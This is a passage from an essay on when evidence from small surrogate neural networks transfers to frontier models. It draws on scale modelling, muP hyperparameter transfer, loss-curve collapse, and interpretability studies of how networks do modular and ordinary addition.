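A researcher who wants evidence for X from surrogate networks can follow the Nottingham experiment and deliberately make the surrogate less like the target by varying the properties that differ between them. If *m* persists through large changes in size, sparsity and data, it is more likely to persist through the remaining changes. It could still disappear at a scale that nobody has tried.

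### When the target is within reach

Crowther and colleagues' argument depends on the target being a system that can't be tested directly, a condition they include in their definition of an analogue experiment. They don't object to using a weight on a string to study resonance in an electrical circuit, because researchers can test the circuit too. They say that if physicists one day detected radiation from a black hole, dumb holes could become ordinary experiments on black holes.

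By this standard, a frontier model is within its developer's reach. The developer's researchers can read and change every weight, record every activation, and ablate any part of the model. They can form a hypothesis by studying a surrogate, then test it on the target itself. They don't understand most of what they can see, which is a serious obstacle, but it differs from the black-hole physicist's, and better methods can reduce it.

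How much the developer's access helps depends on the claim. Testing whether *m* is present may take only a few well-chosen interventions. Testing whether *m* explains most of a behaviour also requires some knowledge of the rest of the model. X is a claim about what training generally produces, and no developer can afford to train enough frontier models to test it directly.

Outside researchers who can see only a model's outputs are nearer to the physicist's position. *Annotated bibliography* (2023), a survey of the philosophy of astrophysics, reports an argument that analogue experiments leave a gap unless we know that the small-scale physics of the two systems is relevantly similar or we can observe the large-scale behaviour of the target. Outsiders can observe a network's behaviour, but their question is about its internal mechanism. Outputs help them only where *m* predicts something distinctive,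 such as an unusual pattern of errors. However, they lack access because of a company's decision, which the company could reverse. Nobody can examine a model that hasn't been trained yet, so the objection of Crowther and colleagues applies to claims about such models until they exist.

Access to the target matters because evidence from it can raise M past the ceiling that limits evidence from surrogates. In the worked example, three surrogates raised M to 0.76, and adding more could never raise it past 0.80. Suppose the developer then runs a fairly unreliable test on the target, which comes out positive 70% of the time if *m* is present and 20% of the time if it is absent. A positive result raises M to 0.92, while a negative one lowers it to 0.54, almost what it was before anyone studied a surrogate.

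## When is one network a scale model of another?

Naval architects predict the force needed to drive a planned ship through water by towing a small model through a tank, measuring the force on it and converting the result to full size. Researchers who study surrogate networks also use a small system to learn about a large one, but naval architects have a theory of which measurements carry over and how to convert them. A comparable theory for neural networks would let researchers work out in advance which findings from a surrogate should hold in a frontier model. Parts of such a theory exist, but they mostly concern the course of training rather than what happens inside a trained network.

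### Physical similarity

Scale modelling extends an idea from geometry. The ratio of circumference to diameter is the same in every circle, so measuring it on a small circle is enough to calculate a large circle's circumference from its diameter. Engineers use ratios that also involve quantities such as speed, force and viscosity. They call these ratios dimensionless groups because the units cancel.

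The physicist Edgar Buckingham gave the method its standard form in 1914 with his pi theorem, earlier versions of which others had proved. According to the theorem, if a complete equation relates *p* physical quantities, and expressing them takes *r* independent base units, the equation can be rewritten to relate only *p* − *r* independent dimensionless groups.

For a pendulum making small swings, the quantities are its period *T*, its length *L*, the mass of the bob and the strength of gravity *g*. These four quantities involve three units (seconds, metres and kilograms), so they form only one dimensionless group, *T*√(*g*/*L*). The mass drops out because no other quantity contains kilograms to cancel it. The group therefore has the same value for every such pendulum, and one pendulum can be used to measure another. In *Physically Similar Systems*, Sterrett finds this reasoning in one of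 Galileo's dialogues, where a character wants to know the length of a string whose top is out of sight. The string swings 20 times while one that is one braccio long (roughly an arm's length) swings 240 times, so it must be 12², or 144, braccia long.

Two systems are physically similar with respect to some behaviour if the dimensionless groups that determine that behaviour have the same values in both. To find these groups, engineers need to know which quantities are in the equation that governs the behaviour, but not the equation itself. Sterrett (2019), in *Scale Modeling*, complains that philosophers rarely describe scale modelling correctly. A model that copies only the original's shape may not bend, float or cool like it, yet some philosophers take a scale model to be just a shrunken copy. Others think computers have made scale models obsolete, although many engineering programs rely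 on data from them.

Sterrett (2009) argues in *Similarity and Dimensional Analysis* that physical similarity is a matter of proportion, and that whether two ratios are equal is an objective question. She is replying to philosophers, who often treat similarity as a matter of sharing features. Because any two things share countless features, Nelson Goodman concluded that similarity "cannot be trusted in the philosopher's study". An engineer judging a surrogate network would ask which ratios govern the behaviour and whether they match. Researchers who defend a surrogate because it is also a transformer trained on text are counting shared features instead.

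The theorem doesn't identify the relevant quantities, and *AI Buckingham* (2026) notes that the same quantities can be combined into infinitely many valid sets of groups, some much more useful than others. Experts can guess wrong about which ones matter. *Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science* (Bolster, Hershberger and Donnelly, 2011) describes experiments on fluid in a heated, rotating container. Whether rotation dominated the flow depended on which of two thin layers near the container's walls was thinner, rather than on whether the ratio of buoyant to rotational forces had reached about one, as one might expect.

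### A ship at 1:25

The resistance *F* on a hull depends on its speed *v*, its length *L*, gravity *g*, and the density *ρ* and kinematic viscosity *ν* of the water. Six quantities and three base units leave three groups:

- **Resistance coefficient**, *F*/(*ρv*²*L*²).
- **Froude number**, *v*/√(*gL*), which compares inertia with gravity and governs the waves the hull makes.
- **Reynolds number**, *vL*/*ν*, which compares inertia with viscosity and governs friction and turbulence.

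The pi theorem implies that the resistance coefficient depends only on the other two groups. If the model matches the ship in both, the two have the same resistance coefficient, so engineers can calculate the force on the ship without knowing the formula that connects the groups.

Suppose the model is 1/25 as long as the ship. To match the Froude number, engineers must tow it at one fifth of the ship's speed, since √25 = 5. In the same water, its Reynolds number is 5 × 25 = 125 times too small. To match the Reynolds number instead, they would have to tow it at 25 times the ship's speed, which makes the Froude number 125 times too large. Matching both would require a liquid with 1/125 of water's kinematic viscosity, and nobody has a practical one.

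In the 1870s the English engineer William Froude found a way round this. He treated resistance as the sum of friction and a remainder that comes mostly from making waves. He towed flat planks, which make almost no waves, to learn how to calculate friction separately. He then had to scale only the remainder, and the Froude number was enough for that.

Suppose the model meets 20 newtons of resistance, of which 12 are calculated to be friction. The remaining 8 newtons scale with *v*²*L*², which is 25 × 625 = 15,625 times larger for the ship, so they become 125,000 newtons. Friction coefficients fall as the Reynolds number rises, so the ship's might be half the model's. The ship's friction is then 12 × 15,625 ÷ 2, or 93,750 newtons, for a total of 218,750. Multiplying all 20 newtons by 15,625 would give 312,500, which is 43% too high.

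Partial similarity of this kind is normal. Sterrett explains that matching every relevant group generally requires a full-size model, so engineers build approximate ones and try to quantify the resulting errors, called scale effects. Sometimes they distort a model on purpose, for example by exaggerating the depth of a model river because the water would otherwise be too shallow to flow realistically.

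Froude's method works because he knew which part of the resistance the mismatch distorted and could calculate that part separately. It also assumes that friction and wave-making hardly affect each other, which is only approximately true. If the distorted part is unknown or can't be calculated, a mismatch can ruin the test. Bolster and colleagues calculate that a 6-metre model of an attack submarine, towed at 10 knots, has a Reynolds number about 36 times too small, which makes it a poor guide to turbulence. No single conversion factor can correct a model that is in a different regime from the original, such as one with smooth flow where the original's is turbulent.

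### What are the ratios for a network?

The pi theorem is little help with networks. It works because physical laws cannot depend on whether we measure in metres or feet. But layers, parameters and training tokens are counts, and have no units to cancel. So the theorem doesn't imply that a network's behaviour depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters rather than on each number separately. Sterrett regards it as an open question whether the concept of similar systems applies outside physics.

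A ratio for networks therefore needs support from a theory of training, or from experiments in which networks of different sizes behave alike when the ratio is the same. *Dimensionally Consistent Learning with Buckingham Pi* (Bakarji, Callaham and colleagues, 2022) shows how to search for dimensionless groups without knowing the governing equations, by testing which combinations of variables best bring the data onto a simple curve, but the method still uses the pi theorem to narrow the search.

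The ratio of depth to width has the most developed mathematical theory. Very wide networks are easier to analyse, so theorists study real networks as departures from the infinitely wide case. In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), these departures are proportional to depth divided by width. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) calls the same ratio the effective depth of a network with random starting weights. A network with 10 layers of width 1,000 therefore has the same effective depth as one with 20 layers of width 2,000. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a result for trained networks that also involves this ratio, but only for networks whose layers are all linear. These results don't establish that the ratio determines which circuits a transformer learns.

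| Candidate ratio | Support so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Depth to width | Mathematical theory | Derived for much simpler networks than trained transformers |
| Training tokens to parameters | Experiments on loss curves, with a partial theory | Tested on loss, not on mechanisms |
| Features to dimensions | Theory and experiments in toy networks | Nobody can count a frontier model's features |
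| How rarely each feature is active | Theory and experiments in toy networks | Depends on the data and on what counts as a feature |

No complete list of governing quantities is known, even for ordinary training on text. A list for frontier models would also have to cover the make-up of the data and later reinforcement learning, and there is no accepted way to express either as a ratio.

### A rule for changing the width

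For one practical problem, choosing a learning rate, AI developers do have something like Froude's rule for towing speeds. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Finding a good one by trial and error is too expensive for the largest models, so developers would like to tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. This fails with the usual settings. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang and colleagues (2022) widened a small image classifier from 256 to 8,192 units per layer, and the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten.

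Their solution, the maximal update parametrization or muP, is a set of rules for adjusting the starting weights and learning rates so that a training step has about the same effect at any width. The reasoning runs:

1. A unit in a hidden layer adds up *n* incoming signals, where *n* is the width. The starting weights are random, so the contributions largely cancel and their sum grows only as √*n*. Starting weights proportional to 1/√*n* keep it steady.
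2. A training step changes the weights in a direction that depends on the signals themselves. The changes therefore reinforce each other, and their combined effect grows as *n*.
3. To cancel this growth, the learning rate for hidden layers must be proportional to 1/*n*. (This is the rule for Adam, the most common type of optimiser.)
4. The embedding layer looks up a vector for each token and doesn't add anything up across the width, so its learning rate should stay the same. If developers lowered every learning rate together, a wide model would hardly learn its embeddings.
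5. The output layer also needs a learning rate proportional to 1/*n*, and its starting weights must shrink as 1/*n* rather than 1/√*n*.

The simplest example of why muP adjusts learning rates for width is a network with one input, *n* hidden units and one output. It computes (*v*·*u*)*x* from its input *x* and two lists of weights, *v* and *u*. With the usual settings, one step of plain gradient descent adds a multiple of *u* to *v*, so the output gains a term proportional to *u*·*u*, which is about *n*. The same step therefore has a hundred times the effect at width 10,000 as at width 100. For this optimiser, muP divides the learning rate for *v* by *n*, so the extra term no longer grows with width. muP also changes how attention scores are scaled.

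Yang and colleagues tuned a model with about 40 million parameters and a width of 256, then transferred the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Because the larger model was 16 times wider, its hidden layers' learning rate had to be 16 times lower, while the embedding layer's stayed the same. The tuning used 7% as much compute as the final training run. The larger model outperformed the published GPT-3 of the same size and was comparable to one twice as large. The comparison was imperfect because the new model also used a different form of attention and higher numerical precision.

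### Do networks of different widths behave alike?

If training is similar at every width, the trained networks might be similar too. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* by training image and language models of various widths under muP. They compared the networks' losses, predictions on individual examples and several measures of their internals, including the attention patterns of transformers.

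The networks became more alike as they got wider. On CIFAR-5M, a set of 5 million small images, networks only 128 units wide behaved almost like much wider ones for a full pass through the data. This took a width of about 512 on the harder ImageNet images, and about 4,000 for transformers on the Wikitext-103 collection of Wikipedia articles. On the harder tasks, narrow networks matched wide ones early in training and then gradually fell behind, so the width needed for agreement grows with the length of training. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks did not make up the difference.

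This is some of the best evidence that a network's internals can carry over from one size to another, because the researchers compared the internals directly. They suggest that very wide networks could help explain induction heads. But their comparisons mostly used summary measures, such as how similarly a layer represents each pair of inputs, and two networks can match on these without sharing a circuit. The transformers also all had the same number of attention heads, whereas developers usually add heads as they widen a model. And Wikitext-103 has only about 100 million tokens, while developers train frontier models on trillions. Since the agreement between networks weakens with training, a width of 4,000 may be far too small to maintain it through a frontier model's training run.

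### Loss curves that collapse

Developers usually train larger models for longer, so a scale-model theory should cover changes in model size and training length together. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters to predict image data or chess moves. They gave each model the amount of data that makes the best use of its computation. From each loss curve, they subtracted the estimated loss that no model could avoid. They then rescaled the curves to show time as a fraction of the full run and the remaining loss as a multiple of its final value.

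The rescaled curves overlapped almost exactly. When the learning rate declined to zero over the run, the curves differed less between model sizes than between random seeds at a single size, for as much as the last half of training. The overlap was also easy to break. In one experiment, the researchers made the amount of data grow too fast with model size, and the curves separated.

In *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, whose depth and batch size also grew with scale. The curves collapsed when the models had the same number of training tokens per parameter, learning-rate schedule and optimiser timescale (the fraction of the run over which the optimiser effectively averages its updates). The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models, which differ in tokens per parameter and in timescale, do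 not collapse. In one of the study's runs, a departure from the shared curve revealed a numerical fault well before the ordinary loss curve did.

These three controls are the closest thing networks have to a tested set of dimensionless groups. But physical similarity is always similarity with respect to some behaviour, and the behaviour here is the shape of the loss curve. Qiu and colleagues also show how little it takes to produce the collapse. Suppose the loss above its minimum is *t*^(−*a*) + *p*^(−*b*), where *t* is the number of training tokens, *p* is the number of parameters and constant factors are left out. Making the best use of computation requires *a* × *t*^(−*a*) = *b* × *p*^(−*b*). At a fraction *x* of the way through training, the loss as a multiple of its final value is then

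(*r* × *x*^(−*a*) + 1) ÷ (*r* + 1), where *r* = *b*/*a*.

The result does not depend on the model's size. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, every model has 1.5 times its final loss a quarter of the way through training. The derivation covers a constant learning rate, and Qiu and colleagues need a further model of training noise for other schedules. Neither the derivation nor the noise model uses any facts about circuits, so models with quite different circuits could show the same collapse.

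### Does muP work for the reason people thought?

Several studies have found that muP often works for reasons other than the ones in its derivation. The derivation assumes that a training step lines up with a layer's inputs much better than random weights do, and that this advantage grows with width. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) found that the advantage soon disappeared at every width in Llama-style language models. From then on, weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, kept training similar across widths. This was a variant of weight decay that muP's changes to the learning rate do not affect. With the standard variant, the learning rate transferred poorly in longer runs. Kosson and colleagues conclude that muP mainly gives wide networks a gentler start, and they could largely reproduce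 its benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually at the beginning.

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, identified four differences between muP and a standard set-up and tried all 16 combinations. Nearly all of the benefit came from muP not lowering the embedding layer's learning rate as the model gets wider. The two results are compatible because Kalra and Barkeshli's standard set-up already lowered the hidden layers' learning rate with width, and it adjusted weight decay in the way that Kosson and colleagues found necessary.

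Since the derivation doesn't describe most of training, it is a poor guide to where the rule will fail, and researchers have had to find the limits by experiment:

- **Set-up:** *u-μP* (2024) reports that in a standard Llama training set-up the best learning rate drifts with width, and that changing the weight decay and the normalisation layers fixes this. The original experiments had hidden the problem by repeating a small dataset many times at a constant learning rate.
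- **Depth:** In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), settings from a small image model worked for wider models of the same depth but not for a much deeper one. Newer rules cover depth as well, and *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) finds that some of them work and others don't.
- **Training length:** *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) finds that longer runs need a lower peak learning rate, even under muP.
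- **Task:** Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, constructed an artificial task on which the best learning rate stayed put up to a width of 8,192 and then jumped.

The jump is a warning for anyone who extrapolates from a series of surrogates.

### From similar training to the same mechanism

Two networks that share a learning rate or loss curve may not share a mechanism. Yang and colleagues noted that if a small model computed the same function as a large one after training, nobody would need the large one. Tuning on a small model is useful only if the best learning rate settles at a small width while the function the network learns keeps changing as width increases.

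Ghosh and colleagues suggest how this can happen. They split each training step into a few directions that reduce the loss most and a large remainder. In their Llama-style models, progress along the main directions was nearly the same at every width and largely determined the best learning rate. Most of the benefit of extra width came from the remainder. In a separate experiment on images, the main directions corresponded to easy examples and the remainder to hard ones. If frontier models work the same way, a mechanism that only large models develop would probably belong to the remainder, and a small model without it would have almost the same best learning rate.

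Another weakness of loss curves is that they are averages. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracks the loss on a million individual tokens and finds that the loss on each one tends to fall fairly abruptly, at widely different times, while the average declines smoothly. Two networks could have the same average curve even if they learned the same skills in a different order, or learned different skills.

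Networks that behave alike can differ inside. A network with two weights in a row can multiply its input by 6 as 2 × 3 or as 1 × 6, and *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) works out what this means for larger linear networks. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), pairs of small networks with different training histories received the same further training. After 10,000 updates, the two networks in a pair differed in accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point on average, but a measure of how much their internal representations reflected their histories was still clearly above zero.

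*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared circuits in three Pythia models and three Qwen2.5 models, with 160 million to 7 billion parameters. To remove 80% of a model's ability to continue a repeated sequence, Venkatesh had to ablate 22 attention heads in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and 28 in the 6.9-billion-parameter one, but between two and six in the Qwen models. The heads that mattered most for recalling facts were in the fifth layer of the smallest Qwen model and the first layer of the other two.

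Venkatesh attributes the difference between the families to attention design. In Qwen models, groups of heads share some of their parts, so a single ablation can disrupt a whole group, and the counts are not strictly comparable. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in their data and training methods. Ablating heads in the first layer might also damage everything the model does, and the control ablations in other layers cannot rule this out. Still, the results do not support the idea that size alone determines how a circuit is arranged, and suggest that attention design belongs on any list of governing quantities.

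Similar training is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because it often occurs whether or not the mechanism is shared. A failure of the training curves to collapse onto one another is more useful, because it can show that a series of surrogates differs in more than size. For example, the larger ones may have had fewer tokens per parameter, which researchers can correct before they compare circuits.

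To use a surrogate as Froude used a model hull, researchers would have to know which quantities govern the mechanism. They could measure, for example, the strength of an induction head in many networks, varying one candidate ratio at a time to see which ratios have to match for the measurements to agree. They would also need to correct for the ratios they cannot match. For a weight-sparse transformer, they would have to know how the missing connections affect the mechanism, and nobody can yet calculate that effect the way Froude calculated friction.

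## When do two networks have the same mechanism?

A researcher who finds a circuit in a surrogate network has to decide what would count as finding the same circuit in a frontier model. The frontier model has different numbers of layers and neurons, and the researcher doesn't know in advance which of its parts correspond to the surrogate's. Froude didn't have this problem, because he measured a force on a model hull to predict a force on a ship. The criterion the researcher chooses affects how likely the finding is to carry over and how much anyone learns if it does.

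### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even ones trained on different tasks. The paper studied image-recognition networks, several of which contain units that detect curves. Its proposal became known as the universality hypothesis, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists it among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability. Unlike universality in physics, it is a claim that the small-scale details themselves recur.

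In a passage that Trott quotes, Olah and colleagues imagine that a strong form of the hypothesis would allow a "periodic table of visual features" that applied to every model. If the hypothesis were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". But the hypothesis does not define "similar", so two people could agree about the result of every experiment and still disagree about whether the hypothesis is true.

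### Five kinds of correspondence

Neuroscientists have a comparable problem when they match cells in different brains, and they use several criteria, such as which genes a cell expresses and what it connects to. Trott proposes five ways in which the circuits of two networks might correspond:

- **Functional:** Parts of both networks do the same job, wherever those parts are.
- **Developmental:** The parts appear at a similar point in training, such as after 2 billion tokens.
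- **Positional:** They are in similar places, either in absolute terms (the third layer) or relative ones (halfway through).
- **Relational:** They connect to other parts in the same way. An induction head, for example, works together with an earlier head that attends to the previous token.
- **Configurational:** They occupy similar regions, or form similar shapes, in the space of possible weights or activations.

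Trott considers only functional correspondence strictly necessary, but other kinds of correspondence can strengthen the case that two circuits are the same. A head's position within its layer is not useful evidence, because the order of heads in a layer is arbitrary and there is no reason to expect head 1 in one network to match head 1 in another.

Trott's Pythia experiment tested two of these criteria, timing and position, on heads that attend to the preceding token. Timing was very consistent, and position much less so. Curves of how this attention grew during training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. But in the 14-million-parameter models, these heads tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and across the four sizes there was only some sign of a peak in the middle layers.

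Anyone who looked for the head only in the same layer would therefore have concluded that some of these networks lacked it. The agreement in timing is impressive, but it may be partly due to all the models learning from the same data. Trott also points out that the experiment measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so it does not establish that they have the same function in each network.

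The list also leaves open how much detail a job's description should include. Both "adds two numbers" and "multiplies the cosine of one angle by the cosine of another" are jobs. Addition is a good test of how much the level of detail matters, because researchers have studied it in both toy networks and large language models.

### How a small network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer does modular addition. Their network worked modulo 113, but a 12-hour clock shows the method just as well. To add 9 and 5:

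1. **Turn the numbers into angles.** Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle: (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5.
2. **Add the angles.** Two identities from school trigonometry do this without ever handling the angles themselves: cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. The results are 0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of 60°. This is correct, since 270° + 150° = 420°, a full turn plus 60°.
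3. **Score every possible answer.** The score is the cosine of the difference between the answer's angle and the result. The answer 2 is at 60° and scores 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

With a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. The networks therefore use several circles with different step sizes and add up the scores. Suppose a second circle moves 150° for each hour. The answers 1 and 3 score −0.87 on it, so their totals fall to 0, while the right answer, 2, has a total of 2. The next-highest totals are now 1, for the answers 0 and 4. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight step sizes in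 their networks and used ablations to confirm the method.

### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the Clock and found that similar networks can learn another one. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59, some with normal attention and others with uniform attention, which gives every position equal weight. Both kinds learned to add perfectly, and both usually placed the numbers on circles. But the networks with uniform attention then used a different method, which the paper calls the Pizza.

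A Pizza network averages the two points instead of adding the angles. The midpoint between 9 and 5 on the clock face is (−0.43, −0.25), which lies inside the circle in the direction of 210°. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 on the clock has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, running from 30° (where the midpoint of 1 and 1 lies) to 210°. The network only has to identify this line, which it can do by doubling the midpoint's angle, since 30° doubles to 60° and 210° doubles to 420°, which is the same direction. Neurons can approximate the doubling with absolute values, which are easy for neurons to compute, whereas the Clock requires multiplying one input by the other.

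The Pizza's distinctive weakness is that, on a single circle, it cannot distinguish between pairs of opposite points. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 4, although the sums are 0 and 2. More generally, the network's score for the right answer shrinks as the inputs get further apart on the circle. For example, the score for 9 + 5 is half the score for 1 + 1.

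This let Zhong and colleagues distinguish the two methods from the outputs. They measured how much the right answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). Their example Pizza network scored 0.17 and their Clock network 0.85. They also cut each network down to its three main circles. The Clock network still got every sum right, while the Pizza network got 91.4% right with three circles and only 32.8% with one.

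They then gradually increased the strength of attention from uniform to normal, and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. The switch came at a higher strength in wider networks, so at an intermediate strength, widening a network could be enough to change its algorithm. Some networks used several copies of an algorithm in parallel, and others, especially deeper ones, did not arrange the numbers in circles.

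### One algorithm or two?

Later work disputes that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) trained 703 small networks on addition modulo 59. They grouped neurons by step size and looked at the shape that each group's inputs formed across all possible sums. In networks with either normal or uniform attention, the shape was the filled disc expected of a Pizza, not the Clock's circle. They found the same disc in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published.

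They also prove that the Clock's circle cannot form at that stage if each neuron's input is a wave in the first number plus a wave in the second, and the network treats the two numbers symmetrically. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

McCracken and colleagues had already proposed a more abstract description that covers both methods, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that a number from 0 to 11 is fixed by its remainders on division by 3 and by 4. The sum 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases, and 2 is the only hour that does the same. Similarly, each step size in a network narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the sets are only approximate. The number of step sizes needed grows with the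 logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. They compare the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their lists differently.

The disagreement is partly about whether to call a difference of degree a different algorithm, which depends on what the description is for. Zhong and colleagues measured a large difference in how strongly the outputs depend on the distance between the inputs, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues find some of that dependence inside both kinds of network. The disagreement is also partly about facts, because the later work implies that the original account of the Clock network was wrong about what its neurons receive. Researchers were still arguing about what one of the most closely studied toy networks does more than two years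 after it was published, even though toy networks are supposed to be the safest surrogates because researchers can analyse them completely.

### Helices in language models

Ordinary addition involves modular addition. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers, so 36 + 59 ends in 5 because 6 + 9 does. A network could therefore compute the last digit by representing numbers on a circle that repeats every 10 numbers.

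In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for this in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right, respectively. They found that the models represent a number by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and its position along a straight line. They call this shape a helix because a circle combined with a line makes a spiral. It takes nine values to specify.

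To check that GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and patched in a representation of the right one. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the correct answer.

| What they patched in | Increase in score at the best layer |
|---|---|
| The model's full activity for the right number | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| A general-purpose summary of the same size | 6.13 |
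| A polynomial of the same size | 3.09 |

The helix produced 86% of the full effect, which is strong evidence that it holds most of what GPT-J uses to add. It did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying a number by 1.5, where the helix raised the score by 5.16 and the general-purpose summary raised it by 6.65.

Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the computation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the final token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert this into an answer. With only 1% of the neurons left intact and the rest set to their average values, GPT-J still completed 80% of the sums.

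They conclude that all three models use the Clock. But they could not isolate the step that distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza, where the model combines the two helices into one. They suspect that the MLPs do this with trigonometric identities. The evidence was also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less effect on the answer.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two versions of Llama 3, and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They argue that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, each of which makes certain answers a little more likely, rather than by using a single algorithm.

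They mainly analysed Llama3-8B. By patching one component at a time, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on the four basic operations, by a measure based on the score of the correct answer. They then narrowed this to about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, and plotted when each neuron was active. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it is one of several neurons that raise the score of 158. An automated procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to some rule of this kind. The matching was fairly lenient, since a neuron counted if the problems that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule predicted.

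The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the inputs to individual neurons rise and fall in waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. A neuron that is active only near the top of such a wave will seem to follow a rule. It might respond to sums ending in 5 if the wave repeats every 10 numbers, or to a range such as 150 to 180 if it repeats every 100. So Kantamneni and Tegmark may be describing the quantities that the model works with, while the other paper describes the neurons that use them.

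The two explanations still differ on a point that experiments could settle. If GPT-J uses the Clock, it forms a single representation of the sum that its later layers depend on, whereas a collection of independent rules needs no such representation. The patching results favour a shared representation in GPT-J, because the helix for the sum had a large effect on the answer, but they do not show that rotation produced the helix.

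### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses a replacement model to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. It finds two parallel paths. One estimates the rough size of the answer, somewhere near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95.

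This partly resembles the helix. The path for the last digit adds modulo 10, as a circle that repeats every 10 numbers would, and the path for rough size could use the helix's straight line. But Lindsey and colleagues describe the last-digit step as a lookup table, with features for particular pairs of digits. The table has to store an answer for each pair, while a rotation applies the same rule to every pair.

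### Longer numbers

All these studies used numbers short enough for the model to read as a single token. Longer sums require carrying from one column to the next, which the toy network never had to learn.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers, which it answers one digit at a time. In the final layer, the model's activations form ten clusters, one for each digit it might write. Each cluster has three parts, one for each possible carry from the columns to the right (0, 1 or 2). The model appears to estimate the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down. For example, if the columns to the right add up to 1.51 in units of the current column, the carry is 1. When the true value is close to a whole number, a small error in the estimate can change the carry, and the answer is typically off by one.

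This picture has no obvious circle. However, Wen and colleagues looked mainly at the last layer, where a model is about to choose a digit and one would expect clusters around the ten digits. Earlier layers could still use circles. The carry is a bigger problem for using the toy network as a surrogate, because modular addition on single tokens has no equivalent step. Even a perfect account of the toy network would leave out the part of the computation where Qwen3-4B makes most of its mistakes.

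### What carried over

Whether the toy result carried over depends on the level of description: representation, algorithm or wiring. A representation is how a network encodes information. An algorithm is the steps the network applies to that information, and the wiring is the set of parts that carry out those steps.

| Level | Toy network | Language models | Did it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
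| Representation | Numbers on circles | Numbers on circles and a line | Largely |
| Algorithm | Clock, Pizza or something more general | Rotation, rules or lookup | Not established |
| Wiring | In the Clock, attention multiplies the inputs | Attention copies the inputs and MLPs combine them | No |

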